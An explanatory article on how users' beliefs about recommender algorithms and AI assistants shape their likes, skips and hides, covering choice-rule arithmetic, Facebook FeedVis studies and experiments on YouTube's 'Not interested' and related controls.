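# What users believe about recommender algorithms and AI assistants, and how those beliefs shape their feedback

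## Why a click depends on what the user thinks it will do

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, songs, posts or products to show a person, largely from records of what that person and similar people did before. Many users know this, so someone who enjoys a video may not press the like button, because a like might fill their feed with similar videos. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) quotes a participant who sometimes likes a song but gives it no thumbs-up, because "I don't want my feed filled with similar artists/videos." The log then records the song as played without a thumbs-up, as it would for a listener who found the song dull.

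Any preference learner, meaning a system that infers what people value from their behaviour or ratings, faces this difficulty. Preference here means how much a person values an item or an answer in itself, apart from any effect of reacting to it. The listener who withheld the thumbs-up had a preference for the song and also a folk theory, which is an informal explanation that a user forms of how a system works and then acts on. Folk theories can cover many topics, such as who sees a user's posts or whether the company listens through their phone. The only part of a folk theory that affects a click is the person's believed dynamics, meaning what they think the system will do in response to each of their actions, whether or not they are right.

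### How recommenders and chat assistants learn from people

Engineers divide user signals into explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a deliberate signal, such as a like, a dislike, a rating or a written request. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the system treats as a signal, such as a click, a skip or dwell time (how long a person stays on an item).

The social network X is an unusually open example because it released the code of its new feed on 19 January 2026, as the trade publication PPC Land reported. For each candidate post, a model estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, including liking the post, replying to it, reposting it, spending time on it, blocking its author and pressing "not interested". The system then combines these probabilities into a weighted score, according to PPC Land.

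This model predicts actions, and its predictions can be accurate. If a person never clicks "like" on the cat videos they enjoy, a good model will correctly predict that they won't click it on the next one. The mistake is in the score, which treats a low chance of a like as a sign that cat videos have little value to this person.

The mistake can also affect what other people are recommended. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, study collaborative filtering, a widely used method that infers one user's tastes from another's. Its data form a huge table with a row for every user, a column for every item and most of the cells empty. The method finds a small number of patterns that account for the filled cells and uses them to predict the empty ones. When one person withholds a like, a cell stays empty, which can change what the method predicts for strangers.

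Chat assistants, by contrast, usually learn from people through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or score answers, and developers use those judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers in the same way. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. The raters are often hired experts who follow written guidelines, and their judgements may not match what ordinary users care about. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how engineers at Meta therefore used feedback from users themselves. They trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a "Love" reaction, and used it alongside goals for helpfulness and safety. Love reactions rose by 28% in live tests. The assistant had been trained to earn these reactions, and whether the increase means that people also valued the answers more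 depends on why they press the button.

An assistant may also have a memory, which stores notes or past chats and retrieves them in later conversations without changing the model itself. A person who types "stop giving me bullet points" may change their own next chat, contribute one data point to a future model that everybody uses, or change nothing beyond the present conversation. The screen looks much the same in each case, so users can easily form folk theories about what their feedback does.

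### Looking ahead, and being right about what comes

Whether a user's belief about the system affects the data depends on whether they think ahead when they react and whether they are right about how the system will respond. These two questions are easy to confuse.

Users give naive feedback when they react only to the current item, without considering what the system will do later. Such a user may be convinced that a single like brings fifty near-copies, but if they still press like whenever a video pleases them, this false belief doesn't distort their feedback because they don't act on it. Users give strategic feedback when they choose a reaction partly for its expected effect on what the system does later. Strategic feedback is misinformed when it rests on false beliefs about how the system responds.

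Surveys show that holding a belief and acting on it do come apart. Fedorova and her co-authors surveyed 100 American users in May 2025. Of these, 92 thought that their interactions affected their own future recommendations, but only 68 had ever interacted with something on purpose to shape their feed, and 62 had avoided interacting for the same reason. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found a wider gap. Its main business is to test how well language models can imitate particular survey respondents, but one of its studies put questions about TikTok and Netflix to 591 real people:

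| | TikTok users (234) | Netflix users (392) |
|---|---|---|
| Think the platform recommends from past interactions | 90% | 93% |
| Give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to get more or less of something | 53% | 54% |
| Scroll faster, or change other behaviour, when they see something they do not want again | 51% | 31% |

(The imitations, incidentally, did badly here. Nearly all the simulated Netflix users steered with their thumbs, so asking a language model to play the user is no way round the problem.)

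In the music study, the figure was about 47%, based on a free-text question about whether people ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. This figure is uncertain because the question gave withholding clicks as an example, and because ChatGPT sorted the answers, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points around the average.

Roughly half of the people in these online panels say they steer their recommendations in some way. But a preference learner learns from clicks, and the strategic share of all clicks could be much smaller than half, because such a survey counts someone who withheld a like once last year the same as someone who does it every evening. This leaves some room for the field's standard assumption that users mostly pick whatever they most prefer at that moment, with some random noise. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) states this assumption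 but allows for exceptions, such as people who answer a question about their tastes inaccurately to change what they get next.

The standard assumption, which Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) call exogeneity in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, is that a person's reaction to an item depends on the person and the item, not on the algorithm that recommended it. They think the exceptions matter. In their example, a viewer loves horror films and also enjoys a few comedies. If the viewer clicks on everything they enjoy, the system classifies them as someone who will watch anything and recommends half comedy and half horror. So they skip comedies they would have liked and get a feed of mostly horror, which suits them better. The paper's formal model shows that such steering can even benefit the platform while the algorithm stays fixed. The clicks become misleading when engineers use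 them to predict what the viewer would do under a different algorithm, where the viewer may have no reason to avoid comedies.

People can steer a feed without reversing the signal they send about their preferences. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu. Many used ordinary behaviour to send the algorithm a message, which the paper calls "intentional implicit feedback". Twenty of the 34 ignored or swiped past posts on purpose, and fourteen clicked on purpose. Much of this feedback matches what the person feels. Someone who dislikes a post may swipe it away faster than they would if no algorithm were tracking them, but a recommender that treats the swipe as dislike still gets the direction right and at worst the strength wrong. However, Li and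 colleagues also describe an illustrative user, a design student with a stale feed, who quickly skips videos of a kind she usually enjoys in the hope of getting something different, and her skips go into the same logs as everyone else's.

### Two users with the same click rate

Some arithmetic shows how badly a learner can go wrong. Let *r* be how much a person would enjoy clicking on an item now, on a scale where zero means indifference. Let *b* be the number of extra similar items they expect to see later because they clicked, and *v* the value to them of each of those extra items. Write *P* for the probability that they click. The choice rule is

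log( *P* / (1 − *P*) ) = *r* + *b*·*v*

The left-hand side is the log-odds of clicking. It is zero when the probability of a click is 50%, positive when the probability is higher, and negative when it is lower.

The rule is a special case of one that Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) use for people steering machines in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. They assume that a person takes each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total value, which is the reward now plus the reward the person expects later. That expectation depends on the person's own beliefs about how the world responds, which may be wrong. If the only actions are clicking and not clicking, and not clicking has a value of zero, the odds of a click are e raised to the power *r* + *b*·*v*, and taking the logarithm gives the rule above. For a person who does not look ahead, the *b*·*v* term drops out,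 whatever they believe.

User A comes across a video they would enjoy (*r* = 1). They expect a click to bring five more like it (*b* = 5) and would rather not have them (*v* = −0.5 each), since the five would take the place of other things. The sum is 1 + 5 × (−0.5) = −1.5. User B does not care for the video (*r* = −1.5) and expects a click to have no consequences (*b* = 0), so the sum is also −1.5.

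| | *r* | *b* | *v* | *r* + *b*·*v* | Chance of a click | Chance if clicks go unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 1 | 5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| User B | −1.5 | 0 | any | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

A and B both click with probability 0.18. A preference learner that ignores beliefs treats the whole sum as enjoyment, so it infers an enjoyment of −1.5 for each of them. This is correct for B, but A's enjoyment is actually positive.

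Even a million more clicks from A would only estimate the sum of −1.5 more precisely, without determining its parts. With *v* at −0.5, an *r* of 0 and three expected extras would fit just as well, and so would an *r* of 2 and seven. This is a failure of identification, meaning that the available data allow more than one value of the quantity to be estimated. Here, the same behaviour fits many pairs of preference and belief. Reddy and colleagues had the reverse problem when they knew what people wanted and tried to work out what they believed. Several sets of beliefs tended to explain the behaviour equally well. In the worst case, with data from just one task, a person's actions fit the absurd belief that every button leads straight to the goal. Cen and colleagues point out that a platform's operator cannot easily tell how much of a user's engagement comes from the item and how much from the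 user's idea of the algorithm.

Now suppose that the service tells both users that it does not record clicks on this page, and that they believe it. A's expected extras fall to zero, the sum becomes 1, and A clicks with probability 0.73. B had no expectations to lose and stays at 0.18. The two preferences, which no quantity of ordinary clicks could separate, come apart at once. The test needs the announcement to be credible, and it needs the announcement to leave the enjoyment itself alone. (A person who would be embarrassed to have a click on record may enjoy the video more in private.)

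Even then, the change in A's behaviour reveals only the product *b*·*v*, which is −2.5, and not the two factors separately. A might expect five extra videos and mildly mind each, or expect one and mind it very much, with *v* = −2.5. Both cases produce the same click data, with and without the announcement, but if a click really brings one extra video, A is misinformed in the first case and correct in the second. Telling a mistaken belief from a strong distaste requires measuring the belief itself, for instance by asking A how many extra videos a click brings.

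If a click really does bring five more, A is right to hold back, even though the learner's estimate of A's taste is wrong. If it brings only one, a well-informed A with the milder distaste would have a sum of 0.5 and would click with probability 0.62. In that case, A usually skips a video worth watching to avoid five more when only one would have followed, and the system records a dislike.

Expectations matter even more for a like than for a click. Clicking a video gets a person the video, so *r* can be large, but pressing like after watching gets them almost nothing right away. Cen and colleagues make the same point about music, where a song may be just as pleasant to hear whether the listener then presses like or dislike. When *r* for the press itself is close to zero, the choice depends mostly on what the person expects to follow, which can either encourage or discourage a press. One of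 their participants gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. In the same notation, a press worth −1 in itself that is expected to bring five extra songs worth 0.5 each has a sum of 1.5, and happens with probability 0.82.

The extra items can also appear in other people's feeds. In the survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 of the 100 people had interacted, or avoided interacting, to influence what others would see. Some wanted to help small creators, and one had avoided interacting with a sensational news post on Facebook to keep from spreading misinformation. For these people, *b* counts appearances in other people's feeds, but the algebra is the same.

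### Random error, and wanting what one does not want

Clicks mislead for other reasons as well, and the remedies differ.

People sometimes tap the wrong thing or hardly look. Models of choice have long allowed for such slips, and the rule above includes randomness, which is why A clicks with probability 0.18 rather than zero. Slips make a preference harder to detect but don't reverse it. Suppose that A does not look ahead, and so means to click on the video with probability 0.73, but one tap in ten does the opposite of what A meant. The observed rate falls to 0.68, still well above one half, and anyone who knows the rate of slips can recover the original probability. A belief, however, shifts A's choices in the same direction every time. A's belief lowered the probability of a click from 0.73 to 0.18, and an engineer who attributed that to noise would conclude that A dislikes the video and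 is slightly erratic about it. Reddy and colleagues build their method on this difference between slips and beliefs. The actions they study look like errors given how the world really works, but make sense given what the person believes. For example, a driver who misjudges ice may brake in a way that would have been fine on a dry road.

Inconsistent preferences are harder to distinguish from false beliefs, since they also distort clicks systematically. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone takes it away. In their model, each person has an impulsive self and a considered one. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the person goes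 straight on to the next item. Otherwise, the considered self decides whether to stay. A long session can therefore mean that the content is good or that the person is acting more on impulse, and these have opposite implications for the person's welfare. A platform in this model that wants users to be happy, but measures happiness by engagement, can make them less happy.

This is also an identification problem, but the hidden quantity is different. The guest eats the chips without needing any theory of how hosts decide on refills. User A has no inner conflict about the video and acts only on a theory of how the algorithm will respond. Cen and colleagues make the same distinction between their work, which studies what users understand about the algorithm, and that of Kleinberg and colleagues, which studies a conflict within the user. In principle, the announcement about unrecorded clicks should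 distinguish the two cases, because it changes what A does, while a guest who learns that the host has stopped counting chips will presumably keep eating.

Both can be at work in one person. Someone who would rather not watch celebrity gossip, but knows they will watch it for an hour if it turns up, has a reason not to click the first gossip video. They are predicting both what the system will do and what they will do, and they may be wrong about either. In the choice rule, their *v* is negative because it reflects their considered preferences, while *r*, the pull of the current video, may be strong. If the sum again comes to −1.5, they click as often as A and B do.

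## Facebook's News Feed and the first studies of users' theories

People withhold a like to keep similar posts away only if they know that something is choosing their posts, and in 2013 many Facebook users didn't know this. The News Feed, the page users saw when they logged in, drew mainly on posts by friends and by pages the user followed, and left most of those posts out. According to Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?*, Lars Backstrom, the engineering manager in charge of ranking, said that a typical user had about 1,500 candidate posts a day and that Facebook picked about 300 of them.

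### A filter that most people had not noticed

For *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) recruited 40 people in and around Champaign, Illinois, using quotas for gender, age, race and socioeconomic status that roughly matched the US population. They asked each person to imagine that a friend had shared a public post, and whether it would appear in their own feed. Twenty-five thought it would, because they believed the feed showed everything their friends posted. If they missed something, they blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or logging in too rarely. The other 15 knew that Facebook left posts out. Social Science Space, reporting on a talk about the study, describes the larger group as unaware or uncertain, so some of the 25 may have been unsure.

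The participants then opened FeedVis, an application the researchers had built. It fetched up to a week of posts and showed everything the person's friends had posted in a left column and what the feed had displayed in a right column. Another view sorted friends by how much of what they posted had appeared in the feed. Many participants were astonished by the length of the left column. Seven had assumed that friends missing from their feed didn't post, and a few thought those friends had left Facebook. Others had concluded that the friends were hiding posts from them because they weren't close.

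Someone who thinks the feed contains everything doesn't expect a like to change it, so *b* in the choice rule is zero and their likes are naive. A preference learner can treat those likes, more or less, as direct evidence of what they prefer. Their missing replies can mislead it, though, because they never saw some of the posts. One participant found a hidden post by a friend who needed support, and said they would have replied had they seen it. If the ranking treats a lack of replies as a sign of a weak friendship, it will hide more of that friend's posts, which makes replies even rarer. The interviews document the missed reply, but nobody traced its effect on the ranking.

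FeedVis also let people correct the algorithm, and they objected much more to how Facebook had ranked their friends than to its choice of posts. On average they moved 43% of their friends to a different category of visibility, but they moved only 17% of the posts in a random sample of ten displayed and ten hidden.

Two to six months later, the researchers emailed all the participants, and 30 replied. Thirteen had started to use the feed's settings, mostly to sort posts by date or importance. Ten had changed how they interacted with friends to change their own feeds. Some had become choosier about likes because a like would affect what they saw later, while a few liked more posts to keep a friend in their feed. A learning algorithm that compared their likes before and after the study would infer that the first group had lost interest in their friends' posts and that the second had become more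 interested. Their tastes had probably stayed the same while their beliefs about the feed changed.

That would make the study a natural test of how beliefs affect feedback if the evidence were stronger. The email asked people whether they had changed how they used Facebook and gave liking more posts and sorting by most recent as examples, which may have prompted some of the answers. The study had no comparison group, and nobody checked the replies against people's actual likes. The paper also puts the share who changed their behaviour at 83% but counts nine of the 30 as reporting no change, which would make the share 70%.

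### Ten theories and two plans

The 2015 paper left the participants' explanations of the algorithm for later work, and *First I “like” it, then I hide it* reported them the next year. FeedVis gave people what the researchers call "seams", visible hints of how an automated system works, such as gaps where a post was missing. With these hints people quickly developed theories, and the researchers counted ten. Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious* quotes a participant on each.

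According to the personal engagement theory, the more a user interacts with a friend, the more of that friend's posts the user will see. This belief can lead users to interact more or less than they otherwise would. One participant who already knew about the filter said, "sometimes I purposely don't interact with people", and called this manipulating the system. A system that learns from interactions would record indifference to posts the participant may have liked well enough.

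The same theory can lead people to like posts they don't care about. In a 2017 talk, Karrie Karahalios, one of the researchers, mentioned people who liked their friends' baby photos and then got tired of it, according to live notes on Joho the Blog. Suppose someone finds a baby photo dull but wants to stay in touch with the parent. Pressing like is worth −0.5 in itself, but they expect it to bring three more posts from the parent, each worth 0.5 to them. The sum is −0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 1, and they press like with probability 0.73. A learner that ignores the person's beliefs infers that they enjoy baby photos.

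The control panel theory is the belief that settings and buttons determine what appears in the feed. One participant thought they no longer saw daily horoscopes because they had hidden some. This belief encourages people to hide posts they don't want to see, which is how the button was meant to be used. The algorithm learns the wrong preference when someone hides a post for another reason.

The other eight theories are in the table below. Its last two columns are deductions from each belief, since the study didn't record clicks.

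| Theory | What people believed | Feedback it could produce | What a learner could wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global popularity | Posts with many likes and comments reach more people | A like or comment meant to spread a friend's post | The person wants more posts like it |
| Loud and quiet friends | Frequent posters crowd out everyone else | Unfollowing a talkative friend to make room | The person dislikes that friend's posts |
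| Format | Plain text reaches more people than photos or videos | Posting text in place of a photo | The person prefers text |
| Original content | An uploaded photo travels further than a shared one | Uploading a photo instead of sharing a page's post | The person has no interest in that page |
| Narcissus | People see more from those who resemble them | Joining a friend's group to see more of the friend | The person is interested in the group's subject |
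| Fresh blood | New friends get extra space | Putting up with a new friend's posts until the boost wears off | The person welcomes them |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook is all-seeing and unknowable | Few deliberate signals, because Facebook knows anyway | The person has no strong preferences |
| Randomness | Facebook picks posts by chance | Naive reactions | Nothing, as far as this belief goes |

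When the researchers asked participants how they would control their feeds, people drew on only two of the ten theories, personal engagement and the control panel. Eight of the 40 could not think of a way to do it. One woman, asked how she would get a post by her cousin to appear, answered, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

The choice rule may explain why the other theories went unused, because most of the ten give users little idea of what a like or a hide will do. Someone who believes that new friends get a boost has an explanation for their feed, but no reason to react differently to the next post. Counting the users who hold a folk theory will therefore overstate how much of their feedback is strategic.

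### Liking a post and then hiding it

The title of the 2016 paper comes from a participant who usually hid posts after liking them. The participant explained that they liked the post but added, "I don't necessarily want to know all about it all the time."

Facebook's engineers had seen the same pattern in their data. Tas and Wang's *A Better Understanding of “Hide”* (2015) explains that the company normally treated a hide as a strong sign that someone hadn't wanted to see a post, but a small group hid nearly every post, including ones they had liked or commented on. Business Insider's *Facebook had to change its newsfeed*, drawing on an investigation by the magazine Slate, reports that 5% of users did 85% of the hiding, and a small subset of those hid almost everything. These people were hiding posts to mark them as read, much as people archive email, but the ranking system had counted their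 hides as dislikes. Facebook then gave hides less weight for these people only, and they began to see more posts from their friends and pages.

Discounting hides works for people who treat the feed as an inbox, because their hides don't indicate what they enjoy. The participant in the 2016 study also liked posts and then hid them, but apparently wanted to see less on the same subject. If Facebook discounted that person's hides, it would ignore a real request. The number of posts a person hides gives some indication of why they hide them, but a like followed by a hide looks the same in either case.

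Engadget's *Facebook to ask users why they hide News Feed content* (2013) reported in July 2013 that Facebook was preparing to ask users why they had hidden a post. Engadget guessed that the question would resemble the one for hidden advertisements, which asked whether the ad was uninteresting, misleading or otherwise unpleasant. None of those answers covers people who hide posts they enjoyed but have finished with.

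The company also worried about the opposite mistake, ranking posts that people love below posts that more naturally attract likes and clicks. Carrigan (2016), in *the rise of human centred data science at facebook*, quotes a Slate passage in which Facebook's Adam Mosseri says that people love some posts without ever interacting with them. Facebook therefore had a panel of users write a short paragraph about every story in their feeds. These paragraphs could reveal posts that users loved but hadn't clicked Like on, though Facebook would have had to ask them another question to learn whether they had held back because of a theory about the algorithm or just hadn't bothered.

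### Surveys, card sorts and a hashtag

Interviews with 40 people can't show how common a theory is. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) tried to measure theories at scale by asking people for metaphors. In their first survey, 3,375 people supplied metaphors for Facebook's News Feed and for Twitter (now X). A second survey, of 1,547 people, used factor analysis, which groups items whose answers tend to rise and fall together. A third, of 1,597 people, repeated the grouping and examined what the metaphors implied. French and Hancock identified four theories: the rational assistant, the unwanted observer, the transparent platform and the corporate black box.

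If the theories' names are a guide, someone who sees the feed as an assistant has a reason to instruct it with likes and hides, which the algorithm may treat as a record of what they enjoy. Someone who sees it as an unwanted observer may avoid clicking on posts about private interests, so the algorithm would not detect those interests. Someone who sees it as a transparent platform would probably react to posts without considering how the algorithm uses those reactions. Someone who thinks a company's hidden interests decide everything may see no point in rating posts, and the algorithm could treat them as having no opinions.

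However, metaphors capture users' attitudes to the system but not the consequences they expect from their actions, which the choice rule requires. Two people may both call the feed an assistant, while one expects a like to bring one extra post and the other expects 50.

DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018), in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, looked more closely at how people believed feeds worked. They interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 at a Midwestern university about Facebook, Instagram or Twitter. During each interview, they noted every factor the person thought might affect who saw a post, then wrote each factor on a card and asked the person to arrange the cards. They then added cards with factors from earlier research and asked the person to revise the arrangement.

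Most participants (89%) drew on their own experience of the platform, and half combined this with what they had heard from friends or the media. One participant, whose brother's Instagram recommendations were a mix of cats and professional wrestling, guessed that the brother had once liked a post featuring the wrestler John Cena. Someone who concludes that a single like affects recommendations for years will hesitate to like anything outside their usual interests, and a system that learns from likes will underestimate how broad their interests are.

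The researchers judged 17 of the 28 theories malleable and eight rigid, and couldn't classify the other three. People with rigid theories tended to rely on their own observations of the platform. One participant with a malleable theory included three times as many factors after seeing the second set of cards, which shows that an interview can add to the beliefs it is meant to record. FeedVis has the same problem. A theory that someone forms in the laboratory can't explain why they withheld a like the week before, so the best evidence on past behaviour comes from people who described their tactics before they saw the tool.

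Twitter users shared theories without being prompted by an interviewer. In February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would rank posts by algorithm instead of showing them in chronological order. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter, although Twitter did not make the changes the article described. For *Algorithms ruin everything*, DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017) collected 102,827 of the tweets and classified 10,050 by hand. About 68% were negative and fewer than 1% were positive.

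Only 2,321 of the hand-classified tweets expressed any theory of the algorithm. About 69% of these theories were abstract, such as the idea that an algorithm would somehow ruin the timeline. Such a belief could lead someone to complain or leave, but it gives them no reason to like one tweet over another. The rest named something the algorithm would favour, usually popular posts or whatever Twitter wanted people to see. People who expected it to favour popular posts might like tweets from small accounts to keep them visible, and an algorithm that learns from likes would treat these as evidence of their tastes.

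In 181 tweets, under 2% of those classified by hand, people said the algorithm would use signals such as clicks to infer what users wanted to see and choose posts accordingly. This is the theory most likely to make people careful about what they click. The figure probably understates how many people held it, because tweets are short, most of these were angry, and nobody had yet used the feed they were angry about.

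### Theories that were right, and theories that expired

"Folk" describes where a theory comes from and doesn't mean that it is false. At the time of the FeedVis interviews, Facebook published some of the signals it used. Penn's *In case you missed it, the Facebook algorithm* lists four of them: how often a user interacted with the person who posted, how many likes, shares and comments the post had received, how much the user had interacted with that type of post, and whether people were hiding or reporting the post. The first, second and fourth are close to the personal engagement, global popularity and control panel theories, respectively.

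Other theories were partly right. The participant who thought Facebook chose posts at random guessed that about 20% of a friend's posts got through, which matches Backstrom's figures for the feed as a whole (300 out of 1,500). The theory that Facebook favored text over photos and videos looks weaker, because The Next Web (2013) reported that Facebook gave photos and videos the most weight and plain text the least. But the ranking also depended on what each user had responded to before, so a participant whose friends preferred to read text could have been right about their own posts.

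A wrong theory can affect other people. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research in which users blocked new mothers for posting too many baby pictures, when the pictures were everywhere because other users liked them. An algorithm that learned from this misinformed feedback would infer that these users disliked the mothers, though they may only have wanted to see fewer baby pictures.

A theory can be right about the direction of an effect and still lead to misinformed feedback if it is wrong about the size. In the choice rule, *b* is a number, and Facebook's list of signals gives no numbers. The company was using close to 100,000 factors by then, according to Eslami and colleagues. A participant who expected one like to bring many more posts from a friend was right that it would bring some, but neither the participant nor the researchers could tell how many. These studies can identify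 strategic feedback, at least as people remember it, but they usually can't establish whether the belief behind it was accurate enough for the feedback to be well informed.

A user's theory can also stop being true when the platform changes. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, imagines a closeted queer woman who believes that Facebook sends posts to people interested in the same subjects. She fills her posts with tags that should keep her family from seeing them. This works for a month, until Facebook changes something. A system that treats the tags as a description of her interests will overestimate how much she cares about each subject. If she keeps adding them after the change, her strategy is now misinformed, but her behaviour looks the same.

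In 2019, DeVito followed 25 LGBTQ+ users through seven weeks of exercises to study how people adapt to platform changes. They drew pictures of how their posts reached people, listed changes they had noticed over four years, and reacted to made-up rumours of new ones. How they adapted depended on how complex their theories were and on their relationship with the platform. DeVito chose people with strong reasons to control who saw their posts, so they may notice changes others miss.

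The ignorance that surprised researchers in 2013 is probably much rarer now. Nearly everyone in the 2025 survey by Fedorova and colleagues thought their interactions affected their recommendations, whereas only 15 of the 40 people in Illinois knew that a filter existed. The samples and questions differ, but the gap is large. Knowing that a filter exists doesn't mean understanding it, though. In Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don't understand how the site's news feed works*, around half of American adults on Facebook said they didn't understand why some posts appeared and others didn't.

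People have also begun to steer their feeds with behaviour that once looked unintentional. The Illinois participants talked mostly about likes, comments, visits to friends' pages and settings, whereas many of the users Li and colleagues interviewed also steered by swiping past posts. Engineers have often treated such implicit feedback as a truer sign of people's preferences than a like because they assume people give it without thinking, but that assumption is no longer safe for these users.

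## What users expect of feed controls and what the controls do

Besides recording likes and clicks, most platforms let users reject content. A YouTube viewer can choose "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" from the menu beside a recommended video, press dislike while watching, or delete a video from their watch history. People use these controls only if they know about them and expect them to do something, so this explicit feedback is harder to interpret than it looks, even though people give it on purpose. A platform that gets no complaints may wrongly conclude that users are happy with what they see.

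YouTube is a good case for studying this because researchers have measured both what its controls do and what users think they do.

### Mozilla's experiment with volunteers

YouTube's help pages told viewers they could influence their recommendations, for example by removing videos from their watch history (Fortune, 2022). Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested this with a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video and recommendation on YouTube. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the results for 22,722 volunteers, who took part between December 2021 and June 2022.

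The extension assigned each volunteer to a group at random. In four of the groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own signals: a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", or a removal from the watch history. In a fifth, placebo group, the button sent nothing, and a sixth group had no extra button. Mozilla wanted to know whether YouTube's controls were like the buttons at some pedestrian crossings, which have no effect on the lights. The five groups with the button differed only in what pressing it did. The button looked the same to everyone who had it, so these groups should have started with the same beliefs about how YouTube would respond to a press.

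After a volunteer rejected a video, Mozilla compared it with each video that YouTube later recommended to them, and counted the recommendation as bad if the two were too similar. Research assistants judged 44,434 of these pairs, and a model trained on their judgements estimated the similarity of the rest of the 163 million pairs. Among the pairs that people judged, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations compared with the placebo. Removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, disliking it prevented 12%, and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

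Bad recommendations made up only about 2.3% of all pairs in the placebo group of Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*. If "Not interested" prevents 11% of those too, a viewer who rejects a video gets about 20 similar ones in the next 1,000 recommendations instead of 23. Few people would notice the difference. Even a control that works well can look broken, because viewers see the unwanted videos that still appear but not the ones it prevented. After volunteers rejected a video, the same channel supplied about four in 1,000 later recommendations in the placebo group and one in 1,000 in the group whose button sent "Don't recommend channel".

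Mozilla also asked volunteers how their attempts to control YouTube had gone, and 2,757 answered. Of those who described using YouTube's controls, 39.3% felt that nothing had changed, 27.6% felt that their recommendations had changed, and 23.0% had mixed experiences, according to *‘Nothing changed’*. About half of this group had therefore noticed some change, so Mozilla's project summary goes too far in stating that people feel the controls do not change their recommendations at all. In the mixed group, the most common complaint was that unwanted videos disappeared for a while and then gradually returned. Some people blamed themselves for this because they had accidentally clicked on a clickbait video.

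The volunteers had chosen to install a tool called RegretsReporter, so they were probably unhappier with YouTube than most viewers. Tubefilter (2022) added that Mozilla has a commercial interest, because its Firefox browser competes with Chrome, which is made by Google, YouTube's owner. Neither point much weakens the comparison between the randomly assigned groups, but the survey can't show how common frustration is among viewers in general.

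YouTube objected mainly to how Mozilla measured whether the controls worked. "Our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints," the spokeswoman Elena Hernandez told the New York Times, in a statement that the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds* reproduces. She said such filtering could create echo chambers. If a control is meant to remove one video or one channel, a similar video from somewhere else doesn't show that the control failed. Some of Mozilla's examples support this objection. In one, a volunteer rejected a Fox News clip in which Tucker Carlson attacked Justin Trudeau, and Mozilla counted a later Carlson clip about transgender people as a bad recommendation. A viewer who rejected the first clip only because they were tired of Canadian politics would disagree. Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, which sets out the methods,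 concedes that pressing a button once perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic, but argues that YouTube gives people no other tools for doing so.

The button may work as YouTube intends and still do less than viewers expect. In that case, viewers' feedback is based on a mistaken belief about what the button does.

### Simulated viewers who kept pressing

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) reports an August 2022 test of ways to remove a topic from YouTube's recommendations. The test used 140 simulated users, each with its own Google account, and 139 of them completed it. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism (atheism that is openly hostile to religion), the American political left or the American political right. It then spent 40 rounds trying to get rid of the topic by a single method. For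 example, in each round, an account assigned to "Not interested" loaded the homepage, pressed that button on the first video from a channel on the topic and refreshed the page. If the homepage had no such video, the account just refreshed it.

Watching the videos had filled 20% to 37% of the top ten homepage recommendations with the topic, depending on the topic. "Not interested" then removed 88% of these on average. The topic's share fell from 18% to zero for the alt-right, from 42% to 2% for antitheism, from 26% to 2% for the political right, and from 28% to 10% for the political left. The samples are small, since each percentage comes from five accounts with ten recommendations each, so 2% is a single video. But the share fell for all four topics, while among accounts that only refreshed the page it rose by 32% on average.

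In the sidebar recommendations that appear beside a video while it plays, however, none of the methods reduced the topic by a statistically significant amount. Liu and colleagues suspect that YouTube chooses these recommendations mostly to match the video on screen, regardless of what the viewer did before. Mozilla also found the controls slightly more effective on the homepage than in the sidebar. A viewer who clears a topic from the homepage and then opens one video about it may see the sidebar fill with that topic and conclude that the button never worked.

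After 40 rounds of "Don't recommend channel", the simulated users' homepages showed almost nothing from the channels they had rejected, but other channels on the same topic still took up 16% to 24% of the page. "Not interested" removed most of those other channels too. This seems to conflict with YouTube's statement that its controls don't filter out topics, at least for someone who uses "Not interested" often enough.

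### Why "Not interested" scored 11% in one study and 88% in the other

The two percentages measure different things. Liu and colleagues measured the share of a ten-video homepage that came from channels on a topic. Mozilla checked whether each later recommendation, on the homepage or in the sidebar, resembled one particular video. Since the controls do little in the sidebar, including it lowers Mozilla's average.

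Unwanted recommendations were also much easier to remove for the simulated users than for people. The simulated users had watched 40 videos on one subject and had no other recorded interests, whereas Mozilla's volunteers brought their own viewing histories and kept watching whatever they liked. Liu and colleagues point out that a volunteer could reject a video and then watch others like it, or press YouTube's own buttons in addition to Mozilla's. Either would make the difference between the groups harder to detect.

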